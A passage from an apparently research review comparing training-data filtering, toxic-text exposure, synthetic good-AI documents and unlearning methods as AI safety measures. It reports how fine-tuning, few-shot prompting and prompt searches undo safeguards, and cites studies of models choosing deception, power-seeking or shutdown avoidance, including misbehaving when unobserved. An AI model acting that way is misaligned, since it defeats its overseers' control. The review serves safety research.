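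Toxicity under steering fell as the share of 4chan text increased to 10%, then rose again, but stayed below the clean model's. With preference training, the ToxiGen score was lowest at 15%. Li and colleagues regard 10% as the best share only for models and corpora as small as theirs, and say other developers would have to find their own by experiment. The extra text did little harm to general ability, as average scores on eight standard tests stayed at 51% or 52% throughout.

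Only one of their experiments involved an attack, an automated search for wording that would make the models comply with 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. The 7.5-point gap is only about one and a half times its standard error, if we treat the two sets of results as independent, so it could be chance. It also comes from the steering strength that damaged the 4chan model's general ability most, and a damaged model may fail to give a harmful answer simply because it writes badly.

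Li and colleagues did not run fine-tuning attacks or use worked examples to draw out toxicity, so their experiment does not measure durability as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology. Steering would offer little protection for an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can run the model without it. The 4chan model without steering is more toxic than the clean one. The experiment is still good evidence that training on toxic text can help a developer who stays in control of a model.

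### Rewritten text, refusals and warning labels

Maini and colleagues also concluded that a model needs some contact with harmful material, but they altered much of it first. They had a language model rewrite web documents with risk scores of 1 to 3 out of 5 so that they explained the context and the harm. A caption for a historical postcard of a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They turned documents with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. They then rewrote these dialogues as articles with a moral lesson, which they call moral education.

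Finally, they inserted a special token, the harmfulness tag, at random positions in unsafe passages but never in safe text. The tags amounted to 5% of each unsafe passage's length. A model trained this way learns to predict the tag where harmful text is likely to follow. At each step of generation, a search procedure can then compare several possible continuations, discard the half in which the tag is most probable, and choose the most fluent of the rest.

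Maini and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different mixtures of data to measure what each part contributed. They then gave all the models largely the same post-training, including examples of refusals. After this, every model complied with few harmful requests. Differences emerged when they fine-tuned the models on harmless school mathematics problems and tried the harmful requests again.

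| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Safest documents only (score 0) | 43.8% |
| With rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |
| With harmfulness tags added | about 8% |

Maini and colleagues explain the rise under filtering alone by saying that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns cannot learn how to respond to them. That cannot be the whole explanation, because post-training included harmful requests paired with suitable refusals. The filter also kept only documents with a score of 0, which excludes even mildly sensitive material and, they warn, risks a significant loss of factual coverage. The filtered model may have been easier to prompt into harmful output because it learned from a narrower range of text, and not specifically because it lacked examples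 of harm.

The later rows of the table support a different claim from that of Li and colleagues, who added unedited abusive posts. A refusal dialogue shows a model both a harmful request and the behaviour its developer wants. If such dialogues make a model safer, the improvement may come entirely from the example of good behaviour. Each row also builds on the one before, so the table does not show the effect of moral education alone, for example.

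The tags are closer to the 4chan experiment because they mark unsafe passages that stay in the training data. They also deliberately create a signal inside the model that indicates harmful text, which the steering experiment was meant to find. Li and colleagues tried two older methods that label training text with its toxicity and then prompt the model for non-toxic output. These scored 22.02 and 18.99 on ToxiGen, not far behind the weakly steered 4chan model's 16.25, but they did much worse on *RealToxicityPrompts*, at 28.32 and 30.09 against 20.09.

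When Maini and colleagues introduced the tags only in post-training, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics fine-tuning, compared with about 8% when the tags had been present from pretraining. Even before any post-training, their safety-pretrained model completed 11% of harmful prompts, compared with 44% for an ordinary model. Part of the benefit was therefore already in the base model and did not come from making later correction easier. But fine-tuning on mathematics is a mild test of durability, and O'Brien and colleagues later tested two of these models more harshly.

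### Documents about well-behaved AI

If good examples matter more than exposure to bad ones, the same should hold for propensities other than toxicity. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model acting as an AI assistant would choose to deceive people, seek power or avoid being shut down. Web text contains many descriptions of AI systems behaving this way, from science fiction to safety research. They suspected that a model might learn to expect this behaviour from AI systems and then act accordingly.

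They trained models with 6.9 billion weights and tested them on 4,174 scenarios, each offering a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one. Their baseline was the unfiltered model from the biology experiment. For a second model, they removed most discussion of AI from the pretraining data using a list of terms, which flagged 9.3% of the data. They trained two others on all the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and behaved either well or badly. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios, which came from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

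| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |

Filtering reduced this propensity, which is evidence against a general rule that filtering works only for knowledge. Adding good examples reduced it much further. The bad examples had a small effect, and since random choice would give 50%, a rate of 51% does not necessarily mean that the model had acquired a preference for misbehaviour.

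The filtered model may have been less misaligned without having a firm disposition to behave well. On a separate personality test, it scored higher than the unfiltered model on traits such as narcissism, and its answers were closer to random. Tice and colleagues think it had a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave. By contrast, many of the documents about well-behaved AI describe a system that considers a misaligned action and decides against it, so the model learns about the temptation and the right response together. Combining these documents with filtering gave results similar to using the documents alone, so seeing ordinary discussion of misbehaving AI apparently made little difference once the model had good examples.

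The effect may be large partly because the synthetic documents closely resembled the test questions. Stories with admirable AI characters produced much worse results, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this may be mainly because the stories were less similar to the questions. The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions shows that the models did not merely memorise answers to particular scenarios, but those questions still concern the same kinds of dilemma in the same two-option format.

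One of their results does resemble the findings on 4chan text. All the models received the same post-training, first on example conversations and then on preferences. Afterwards, the model that had seen extra documents about misbehaving AI made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model, although it had made more before post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure had made the behaviour easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues would predict.

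Two details weaken that interpretation. First, the model's rate of misaligned choices had already dropped sharply near the start of midtraining, before any post-training, even though documents about misbehaving AI still made up the same share of its data. The researchers have no clear explanation for this drop. Second, when they added such documents only near the end of base training, the model remained more misaligned after post-training. If exposure helps at all here, the benefit seems to depend on its timing, which neither the toy network nor the 4chan experiment tested.

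The good examples had a more consistent effect. After post-training, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Adding the examples lowered average performance on seven standard tests by 2 to 4 points. Tice and colleagues also report that the effect persisted after further training on harmless material. However, the good examples did not stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of unsafe examples.

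### Rewriting hateful text

In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), Shao, Wang and colleagues argue that correction after training cannot fully suppress toxicity, and that developers should remove it from the training data while keeping the meaning of the text. In their method, a language model rewrites a hateful passage. A second, smaller model trained on hate speech is used to identify the tokens a hateful writer would favour, and the method makes those tokens less likely during the rewriting. It produces several versions and selects one that is low in toxicity and close in meaning to the original.

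Shao and colleagues fine-tuned four existing models on the rewritten text. They generated 25 short continuations of each ToxiGen prompt and measured the proportion of prompts for which at least one continuation was toxic. For GPT2-XL, the smallest of the four, the proportion fell from 0.54 to 0.18. For the three larger models, it fell from between 0.59 and 0.79 to between 0.13 and 0.16. They had left statements about disability out of the rewritten data, but toxicity fell in that category too, from 0.40 to 0.19 in GPT2-XL.

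The experiment did not test what happens when a model never sees toxic text, so it does not directly challenge the case for exposure. All four models had already been pretrained on ordinary web data, and the researchers changed only what came afterwards. The models had therefore seen toxic text early, as Li and colleagues recommend, before being trained on polite versions of hateful statements. The result is compatible with either view of filtering, and it fits well with the evidence that good examples are effective.

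The models also became more repetitive. In GPT2-XL, a measure of the variety of three-word sequences in the output fell from 0.46 to 0.22. A model whose 25 continuations resemble one another has fewer chances to produce a toxic one, so some of the improvement may come from the loss of variety. Perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict and so probably less fluent, rose from 17.53 to 21.45 for GPT2-XL and from 7.46 to 18.42 for LLaMA2-7B. Shao and colleagues acknowledge the decline in quality. To learn whether rewriting a corpus works better than leaving the toxic text in, someone would have to pretrain one model on each version and give both the same post-training.

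## The hypothesis that knowledge and propensities differ in kind

Li and colleagues and Maini and colleagues concluded that a model needs some contact with bad material to avoid producing it. The biology models, however, were protected by having very little contact with their target subject. To reconcile these results, O'Brien and colleagues speculate in one paragraph of their discussion that the other groups' conclusion holds for propensities but not for knowledge.

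### The argument and its premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

- Some harmful outputs require precise facts.
- A model learns those facts from a small subset of its training documents.
- A model that never saw those documents cannot easily work the facts out from everything else it has read.
- A propensity, such as insulting people or attempting whatever a user asks, requires no such facts.

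O'Brien and colleagues' argument depends on the unstated assumption that missing facts are hard to work out. If a model could deduce specialised biology from school textbooks, removing the specialised papers would achieve little.

If the premises about facts are true, filtering the right documents out of the training data leaves the model unable to answer correctly. No prompt can elicit a fact that the weights do not contain, so an attacker has to supply it from another source. Filtering does not block a propensity in the same way, because even the politest training text available contains all the words needed for most insults.

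The premises imply that ignorance cannot rule out propensities, but filtering may still affect them. The premises are therefore consistent with the drop in misaligned choices that Tice, O'Brien and colleagues achieved by filtering.

If toxicity requires no special knowledge, filtered and unfiltered models should be about equally easy to provoke. Explaining why exposure to toxic text might make a model safer therefore requires another claim, such as Li and colleagues' claim that exposure gives later training a clearer target. The hypothesis combines a new claim about knowledge with an existing one about propensities, and either could be true without the other.

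The premise about working facts out is the easiest to doubt, because a model might infer some facts from related ones, though not a fact like a laboratory's telephone number. Methanol boils at 65 °C and propanol at 97 °C, so a model that had read about both but never about ethanol might guess the midpoint, 81 °C, for ethanol. That is close enough to pick the right answer, 78 °C, from four options.

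*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes experiments on this question in which withholding the training data for a capability delayed it by a predictable amount, because progress on the rest of the corpus made up for the missing data. One of the capabilities was naming the capitals of countries, in a model with 7 billion weights trained on web text. Capitals are a clear example of precise facts, but web text probably contains many indirect clues to them, such as news reports that place a country's ministries in a particular city, and far fewer clues to an obscure laboratory result.

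The same experiments found that filtering leaves a deficit that grows as models improve, but that the missing capability also becomes easier to acquire once the filtered data are restored. Only the first finding could reassure a developer. The hypothesis's claim that a model "cannot easily work the facts out" is therefore a matter of degree, which depends on both the fact and the model.

### The test on two small assistants

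O'Brien and colleagues tested their hypothesis directly once, in an appendix. They used two assistants from Maini and colleagues, each with 1.7 billion weights, one trained on ordinary data and the other on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. They also made versions of each with extra defences, including circuit breaking, either alone or combined with latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well while its internal activations are under attack.

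They then tried to make every version comply with harmful requests, using few-shot prompting, an automated search for prompts, shifts in activations and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned on 3,900 examples of compliance for five passes, in 1,218 steps of 16 examples each. They scored the attacks on 250 requests kept out of the training examples, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade the responses.

On average, the filtered versions were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered ones. In the main text, O'Brien and colleagues say more cautiously that filtering did not consistently improve resistance. Under few-shot prompting, the filtered versions were substantially more vulnerable. Neither the prompt search nor the activation shifts had much success against any version. All the versions had similar general ability, so a difference in competence is unlikely to explain the few-shot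 result.

In the biology study, O'Brien and colleagues put 16 worked examples in the prompt, and the filtered models still showed less of the unwanted knowledge than the unfiltered model. Filtering therefore helped against few-shot prompting in this case, although it made models more vulnerable to the same attack when the target was compliance.

Circuit breaking also worked better on one target than on the other. A little retraining on biology undid it, but O'Brien and colleagues judged it effective on the assistants, where they judged filtering ineffective. If the two targets were alike, we would expect the same defence to work better on both.

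The fine-tuning result is roughly what the premises predict, since removing facts should not protect against a behaviour that doesn't depend on them. The few-shot result does not follow from the premises alone. It fits the borrowed claim that exposure helps, but the filtered assistant may also have been weaker for another reason, such as learning from a narrower range of text.

The comparison with the biology study is also loose, because much more than the target changed:

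- **Size.** The assistants had about a quarter as many weights as the biology models. O'Brien and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that the results would hold for large models.
- **Instruction training.** The assistants had learned to refuse harmful requests, and the worked examples had to overcome that habit. The biology models had no such training, so the only obstacle was what they did not know.
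- **What the filter removed.** The biology filter looked for one subject. Maini and colleagues scored text for harm in general, and their categories of harm run from harassment, which needs no special facts, to malware, which needs a good deal of technical knowledge. Their filter probably removed some facts along with the bad manners.
- **Grading.** The biology questions have fixed answers. For the assistants, GPT-4o judged whether the model had refused, then rated from 1 to 5 how correct and how specific its response was.

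The grading complicates the result most, because a model that agreed to help and then wrote nonsense should have received a low score, so the test did not measure willingness alone. To do worse than the unfiltered assistant, the filtered one had to give answers that GPT-4o rated as reasonably correct and specific. Either most of the requests needed little precise knowledge, or the filter had left that knowledge in place, or GPT-4o could not distinguish good answers from bad ones without an answer key.

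The experiment is therefore modest evidence for the hypothesis. Tice and colleagues' study matches the biology study more closely, and filtering did reduce a propensity in their models. But they did not test whether few-shot prompting could bring the misaligned choices back, so their result does not contradict what happened to the assistants.

### How much an attacker has to supply

Another interpretation, which goes beyond what O'Brien and colleagues claim, is that the two targets differ only in how much information an attacker has to supply. After reading three insults, a model can write a fourth, because it already has the words and the examples show how to use them. But three correct answers about enzymes do not contain the answer to a fourth question, so an attacker would have to supply more of the missing facts.

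This would account for the effect of worked examples in both experiments, and for what happened when O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers on the target subject, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Filtering had removed the facts but left the ability to use them, so the models needed only one passage to answer a question. Someone who can find the right passage could also read it themselves, and O'Brien and colleagues note that the model would then add little.

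Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a way to measure the amount supplied. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length in bits of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a chosen score:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

T is the task, δ the score and θ the model's weights. The program P contains whatever someone adds to the model, such as a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, in compressed form. The information that the model holds about the task is then the saving it provides:

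I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

C(T, δ) is the length of the shortest program that performs the task without the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using the reduction in program length that a model allows to assess the release of open weights. If the reduction is small for a dangerous task, publishing the weights does not make the task much easier. By this measure, a filter succeeds if an attacker needs nearly as long a program with the model as without it.

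Their measurements show that a small addition can bring out an ability that pretraining has already provided. On school mathematics problems, the three pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with nothing added. A program of 4,358 bits, less than 550 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. Nothing they added to a 7-billion-weight model with random weights raised its mathematics score above 1.1%, whereas the pretrained version reached 67.6%. On a test of following instructions about the form of an answer, the random model reached 26.6% and the pretrained one 68.5%. It seems that a model can acquire some aspects of how to answer without having any knowledge.

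The amount of information supplied does not neatly separate propensities from abilities. To reach its best score, the pretrained 7-billion-weight model needed about 5 million bits for mathematics and 25 million for following instructions, which is closer to a propensity. These figures are upper limits, since someone may yet find shorter programs, but they don't support a rule that propensities always need little information.

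The calculation also depends on what counts as the task. Someone who knew all 1,273 four-option questions in WMDP-Bio in advance could supply the answers in 2,546 bits, at two bits per question, which is less than the length of the program that elicited the mathematical ability. Supplying a body of facts takes many more bits because nobody knows beforehand which facts a user will need.

The choice of measure can make an even larger difference. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens, from the training data of a model with about a billion weights. They then fine-tuned the model on medical papers, and after only 100,000 tokens it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. In the biology study, the filtered models still did not match unfiltered ones at answering questions after 305 million tokens, which is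 about 3,000 times as much text and more than 100 times as large a share of the original training data.

The models, the subjects and the standard that the filtered models had to reach all differed. But much of the contrast may come from measuring how well a model predicts text in one case and how many questions it answers in the other. A model can become better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary, abbreviations and stock phrases. A novel's worth of text may be enough to teach it this style. The loss on a scientific subject's papers therefore reflects both their style and the facts in them.

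Glarou and Jaggi also trained a second model, interrupting ordinary training every 50 steps to take one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents, which made the model less likely to predict that text. An attacker had to supply 2.09 million tokens for this model to catch up, about 20 times as many as for the first. Training against the removed documents therefore gave more protection than leaving them out, even though neither model had learned medicine from them in the ordinary way. This is very different from mixing 4chan posts into the corpus, but contact with unwanted text did help to keep out knowledge, which weakens the idea that such contact is useful only against propensities.

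The interpretation also does not readily explain why the filtered assistant from Maini and colleagues was more vulnerable than the other one to the same kind of few-shot attack. The amount the attack supplied could explain this only if the filtered model needed less, and it is not obvious why it would.

### Cases that fit neither side

Using coded slurs is a toxic behaviour that depends on specific knowledge. A word or number that looks innocent to outsiders can be an insult to those who know the code, and a model must know what it refers to in order to use or recognise it. If the hypothesis is right, a filter might prevent a model from learning the code but leave its ordinary hostility unchanged.

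Some indirect evidence supports this. When Longpre and colleagues filtered out toxic text, models became worse at recognising toxicity mostly in statements that people had written to fool classifiers. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports a related pattern, in which filtered models could tell text in the removed subject from other text about as well as an unfiltered model, but struggled with distinctions within the subject. A model with a similar gap in its knowledge of toxicity might recognise an angry post but miss a coded one, which is the kind a human moderator most needs help with.

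O'Brien and colleagues tried to train assistants to give willing but incompetent help, which would show the propensity without the knowledge. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite harmful answers to be cooperative and plausible but unworkable, then trained the assistants on the rewritten answers. The method was largely ineffective as a defence. The examples may have taught the assistants to comply without displacing the correct information they already held. Here, knowledge and propensity are better seen as two ingredients of the same output than as two kinds of output.

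Programming is a skill rather than a fact or a manner. It requires some facts, such as the names of functions, but also the ability to break a problem into steps, which a model can learn from mathematics or even from product assembly instructions. A filter could therefore remove most computer code and still leave the model with much of what a good programmer needs. The experiments on withheld data included a comparable skill, protecting the king in chess. Progress on the rest of the training data made up for the missing examples there too, so filtering delayed the skill but did not prevent it. A model trained on data without code might likewise learn to program quickly once someone gave it code. Filtering out a rare programming language is more promising, because the model would mostly lack vocabulary and rules of syntax.

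Persuasion is even harder to classify. Most persuasive writing needs no specialised facts, and examples are everywhere, in advertisements, sermons and closing speeches to juries. A filter therefore could not remove it, as the hypothesis would predict for a propensity. But a few good speeches in a prompt will not make a weak model persuasive, so persuasion is not a manner that a model can pick up from a handful of examples. It seems to depend on general language ability and an understanding of people, which developers want to keep. Persuading a particular person may also require facts about that person, which a filter could remove. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor the two groups they were responding to tested persuasion itself, so this argument rests only on the hypothesis's premises.

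Even adherence to a set of principles, which O'Brien and colleagues list as a propensity, depends partly on knowledge, since a model cannot follow a principle it has never encountered. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, descriptions in the training data became tendencies in the model. They also see a case for removing detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because a model might use those accounts to infer when someone is watching. Misbehaving only when unobserved is a propensity, but it may require technical facts that a filter could keep out of the training data.

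These cases suggest several differences of degree rather than one sharp line. Outputs differ in how much precise content they need, how many documents teach it, and how much of it a model can work out from other text. The table gives rough judgements, not measurements.

| Output | Precise content needed | Where a model could learn it | Can it be worked out from other text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a specialised biology question | A great deal | Mostly scientific papers | Seldom |
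| Ordinary insult | Almost none | Throughout the web | Easily |
| Coded slur | The meaning of one term | A few communities, and articles about them | Seldom |
| Working computer program | Some | Code and manuals, but also mathematics | In part |
| Persuasive speech | Little, unless aimed at one person | Throughout the web | Largely |

Specialised biology and ordinary insults are at opposite ends of every column, so they look like different kinds of thing. A coded slur is toxic but has more in common with the biology question, and on these criteria it should be easier to filter out than the ability to program. Filtering should work best when an output requires precise content that appears in few documents and cannot be inferred from other text, whether we call that output knowledge or a propensity.

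## Whether further training brings back what was suppressed

A rival to the hypothesis about knowledge and propensities explains the contrast by when a developer intervenes rather than by what the developer wants to remove. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), citing Maini and colleagues among others, argues that behaviour a model acquired in pretraining is hard to remove in post-training, so the stage at which data enter training determines how durably they shape the model. If only the stage mattered, further training should bring back any fact or manner of responding that post-training suppressed, while anything the developer kept out from the start should stay out.

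### What post-training does to behaviour

Researchers have long suspected that post-training hides behaviour without removing it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used form of preference training. They trained a model on 24,576 prompts, each with a harmless and a toxic continuation. The model became less toxic, but they found that the internal mechanism behind toxic text was still there and that the model had learned to bypass it.

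That mechanism consists largely of neurons that promote particular words. A neuron's key vector determines which activations switch it on, and its value vector determines which words it promotes. If DPO had removed the mechanism, these vectors should have changed. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, later checked the 2,000 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity and found that DPO had hardly changed the direction of either vector. Instead, it had made small changes to activations across many tokens and layers.

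Jain, Kirk, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, had already reached a similar conclusion about abilities. In their experiments, fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying abilities. It usually added a small transformation, which they call a wrapper, that made an ability look as if it had changed. When they fine-tuned the model again on a task that needed the ability, the model began using it after only a few steps. They warned that developers could accidentally remove a safety wrapper while fine-tuning for a seemingly unrelated purpose.

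Later work mostly supports this. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) reviews the field and concludes that a low score straight after unlearning can reflect suppression rather than durable removal. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that makes a model forget everything outside a chosen field, including how to give harmful answers. Fine-tuning the resulting model on 400 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the success rate of attacks to about 40%. The paper's explanation is that the method suppressed the harmful abilities without erasing them.

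Further training does not always bring back what was suppressed, though. *DurableUn* (2026) reports a test of four unlearning methods using 50 training steps on 200 Alpaca examples. For three existing methods, scores on the forgotten material rose from 0.028 to 0.436, from 0.011 to 0.222 and from 0.037 to 0.113. For the paper's own method, the score fell from 0.040 to zero, but 50 steps on unrelated text is a mild test.

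### An attempt to erase toxicity from a trained model

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues argue that post-training can last if it changes a model's representations and not only its outputs. Their method, REPO, uses the same paired continuations as the DPO study. At each token, a small classifier tries to tell from the activations in the last layer whether the continuation is toxic. The training procedure adjusts the model so that the classifier fails, and at the same time holds the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original ones. It minimises

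α × L_retain − (1 − α) × L_class

L_retain measures how much the predictions on harmless continuations have changed, L_class is the classifier's error, and α sets the balance between them. Because of the minus sign, training rewards the model for increasing the classifier's error.

Matching the model's last activations, h, after toxic and harmless text should work because the model computes a score for every possible next token from h, as Wh + b. If a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same prompt lead to the same h, the model must predict the same next token after both. It can then continue the toxic text only in ways that it would also continue the harmless text. In practice, the activations match only approximately.

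Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tested REPO on two sizes of GPT-2 and on Gemma 2B, none of which had received instruction or safety training. The table gives average toxicity on *RealToxicityPrompts*, from 0 to 1. Before treatment, GPT-2 Medium scored 0.513 and Gemma 2B 0.486. RMU, like circuit breaking, is an unlearning method that works on activations.

| Model and method | After treatment | Fine-tuned on 10 toxic examples | Fine-tuned on harmless examples | Automated prompt search | Attack on activations |
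|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.207 | 0.208 | 0.308 |
| GPT-2 Medium, DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.237 | 0.660 | 0.315 |
| GPT-2 Medium, RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.362 | 0.389 | 0.525 |
| GPT-2 Medium, circuit breaking | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.314 | 0.393 | 0.335 |
| Gemma 2B, REPO | 0.215 | 0.257 | 0.216 | 0.217 | 0.217 |
| Gemma 2B, DPO | 0.244 | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.269 | 0.248 |
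| Gemma 2B, RMU | 0.356 | 0.579 | 0.344 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| Gemma 2B, circuit breaking | 0.412 | 0.402 | 0.421 | 0.428 | 0.415 |

REPO gave the lowest toxicity in every column for both models. It was especially effective against the prompt search, which pushed GPT-2 Medium above its original toxicity when DPO was the only defence. But training on ten toxic examples undid 29% of REPO's improvement on GPT-2 Medium ((0.294 − 0.206) ÷ (0.513 − 0.206)) and 15% on Gemma, compared with 46% and 25% for DPO. The attack on activations undid about a third of the improvement on GPT-2 Medium for both methods.

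These results support the claim that REPO is harder to undo than DPO, but not the stronger claim that it erases toxicity, because the attack was tiny. By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues used 3,900 examples to fine-tune assistants to comply with harmful requests. REPO also left the key and value vectors of the toxic neurons almost unchanged, although it changed how strongly those neurons fired far more than DPO did. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues did not report the most direct check, which is whether a newly trained classifier could still detect toxicity in the treated model. They also did not compare REPO with a model that had seen less toxic text in pretraining.

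The column for harmless examples fits poorly with the account based on stage. All these methods act after pretraining, yet harmless fine-tuning brought back very little toxicity in seven of the eight cases. The exception is DPO on Gemma, where harmless and toxic examples gave identical scores on two test sets, so the table may contain an error. The attack was again small, with three passes over either 100 or 1,000 examples (the paper gives both numbers), and a longer one might have restored more toxicity.

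Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues had judged effective at keeping assistants from complying with harmful requests, worked poorly against toxicity. On GPT-2 Medium, further training on ten toxic examples raised the toxicity score well above the untreated model's. On Gemma, the method had barely lowered toxicity even before further training. Its success with assistants is therefore weak evidence that post-training is well suited to suppressing propensities in general.

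### How circuit breaking and RMU suppress knowledge

Circuit breaking and RMU (short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) both work by disrupting the activations that a particular kind of text produces. For circuit breaking, O'Brien and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights at each of six layers. Training pursued two goals. On text from the retain domain, the activations should stay as they were. On text from the forget domain, the new activations h should be at right angles to the original ones h₀, so that

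(h · h₀) ÷ (|h| |h₀|) = 0

Any later layer that looks for information along the old direction then finds nothing there. RMU instead pushes the activations for forget text towards a fixed random direction u, by minimising

|h_forget − c·u|² + α × |h_retain − h₀_retain|²

The constant c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets how strictly the second term protects everything else. The version of RMU that Glarou and Jaggi used changes only a middle layer and the two layers before it.

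Neither objective refers to facts, so a change that garbles the signal passing through a few layers can satisfy either one. The rest of the network can keep whatever it had learned to do with a clear signal. If that is what happens, ordinary training might restore the signal.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their biology models on Wikipedia articles, using the same settings as in their attack with biology papers. Before fine-tuning, circuit breaking and filtering had given comparable protection, with circuit breaking slightly better on multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better on the fill-in test. During fine-tuning on the Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even when combined with latent adversarial training. The filtered models' biology scores did not change.

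The filtered models serve as a control. Because they did not improve, the circuit-broken model must have recovered something it already contained. This is the biology study's strongest evidence that the two safeguards differ in kind, not just in strength.

However, it covers only two closely related defences. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, because it takes a lot of computation and had resisted attacks poorly and damaged the model's fluency in earlier tests. They also found that adding circuit breaking to filtered models made them more resistant to worked examples in the prompt and stopped them from answering biology questions even when the prompt contained the relevant abstract. But no combination of defences held up when the model was fine-tuned and then given the abstract along with the questions.

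In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford report that filtering is ten times as robust as RMU. They fine-tuned models on medical papers and counted the tokens each one needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion weights, the model treated with RMU needed 13 times fewer tokens than a model trained on data in which a placeholder replaced the medical tokens. It needed only 1.5 times fewer than a model trained on data with whole documents removed, the method closest to that of O'Brien and colleagues. The tenfold advantage therefore applies to only one form of token filtering. O'Brien and colleagues also claim a more than tenfold advantage, but they compared filtering with circuit breaking and measured question scores, so neither result confirms the other.

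In Rathi and Radford's experiments, RMU's resistance to attack also fell faster with model size than that of any filtering method, even though the RMU model was much worse than the filtered models at predicting medical text before the attack.

### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

If unlearning fails because the old weights still hold the knowledge, a developer could try moving the model's visible behaviour into new weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They applied RMU or one of two other unlearning methods to a model, then used distillation, which meant training a new model from random weights to reproduce the first model's outputs. They ran one set of experiments on Korean and English text and another on arithmetic. The new model trained on the same dataset, and for the same number of steps, as the original had in pretraining.

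According to Rathi and Radford's summary, a model made this way can match one trained only on harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues say the result supports their own, but note that the models had at most 500 million weights and that the attacks lasted at most 500 steps.

The copy was trained on the same data as the original, including the unwanted text, but it learned to match the unlearned model's degraded predictions instead of the actual next tokens. Whether the content comes back therefore seems to depend on whether training ever fitted the weights to it, and leaving the documents out is just one way to prevent that. This fits the idea that a model cannot easily recover a fact it never learned. The result also shows that a suppression method can be shallow and still produce outputs good enough to learn from. Training the copy takes what amounts to a second pretraining run, so the approach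 is most useful when a developer cannot tell in advance which documents to remove.

### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi tested the effect of training stage most directly, because they used the same objective and the same documents at two stages. They trained one filtered model with 521 million weights against the removed medical documents at intervals during pretraining, and another only after pretraining had finished. The two models ended with nearly the same loss on general text.

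The model that received the treatment after pretraining needed only 1.06 times as much medical text as a model with filtering alone to match the unfiltered model's loss on papers from PubMed, a medical database. The model that received it throughout pretraining needed 13.5 times as much. The target was the same in both cases, so the stage of intervention makes a large difference for knowledge.

Starting suppression earlier in pretraining was not better, however. When Glarou and Jaggi kept the number of suppression steps fixed but started them 60% of the way through, the figure rose from 13.5 to 16.0 at 521 million weights and from 4.1 to 6.8 at 224 million. The late start did more harm to general biology, so it was not better overall. But the benefit can't come simply from starting before the model has learned anything. It may come from letting ordinary training continue between the suppression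 steps, so that the model develops its other abilities without the suppressed knowledge.

A model can become much worse at predicting the removed material without the removal lasting any longer under further training. Optimisers keep running averages of past adjustments. In one experiment, sharing these averages between the two kinds of step made a 224-million-weight model far worse at predicting medical text than keeping them separate. Nearly all of the extra deficit vanished in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the model needed less text to recover than one with separate averages.

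The next table shows how many million PubMed tokens each model needed to match the loss of an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Treatment | 113M weights | 224M | 521M | 1.03B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

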